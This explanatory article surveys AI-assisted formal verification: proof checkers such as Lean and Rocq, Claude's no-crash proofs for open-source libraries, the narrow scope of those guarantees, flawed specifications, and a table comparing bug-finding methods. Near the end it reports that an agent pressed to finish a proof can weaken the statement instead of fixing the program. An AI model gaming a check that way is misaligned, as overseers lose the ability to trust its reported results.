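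A proof checker nearly eliminates the problem with repeated attempts. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the example with 100 tasks, the chance that a wrong attempt passes would be close to zero instead of 10%, so 20 attempts would add almost no false passes.

Proof checkers can contain bugs, but it is easier to make them independent of one another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean, a widely used checker, in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Mathematicians already depend on Lean for proofs far too long for anyone to read, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which has about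 17 million lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest application of formal verification to ordinary software so far. Together with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started with existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into mathematical statements that the program would exit normally, then proved them. Rocq, a separate proof checker, verified the results. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines.

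The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that a fuzz test would rarely reach. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions, so the proofs for those libraries do not cover the older code that people may still be running.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The programs must also be single-threaded and statically linked, meaning each includes all the library code it needs. A copy of the same library compiled for another kind of processor is a different program, so the proof does not directly cover it.

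The proofs cover the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, counts this as progress but points out that users still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to name the properties a proof covers instead of calling software "formally verified". *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an example of why, in which fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run, and the proof did not cover that code.

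Exiting normally is also a weak property, because a program can have it and still return the wrong answer to every question. Google DeepMind proved a stronger property for the messaging app Signal. The compiled encryption code matches a specification of what it should compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

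The specification can still be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, gives an example from a benchmark of mathematical translation. A model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

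In one test, frontier models described real systems in a formal language. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the code. An agent under pressure to finish a proof can also weaken the statement it has to prove instead of fixing the program, and the proof checker will accept the result. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), in which agents proved textbook algorithms correct, names auditing specifications as the most prominent remaining challenge.

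Stating the right rule can help even without a formal proof. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared ways to find bugs that break a program's intended rules but rarely cause a crash. The test set had 21 known bugs. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and the corrected versions behaved differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5:

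| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

Reading the code worked far better than fuzzing, although the final confirmation still came from running both versions. The results may be inflated because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. The results in the column for known rules are also optimistic, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke. A developer looking for an unknown bug would not know which rule to state.
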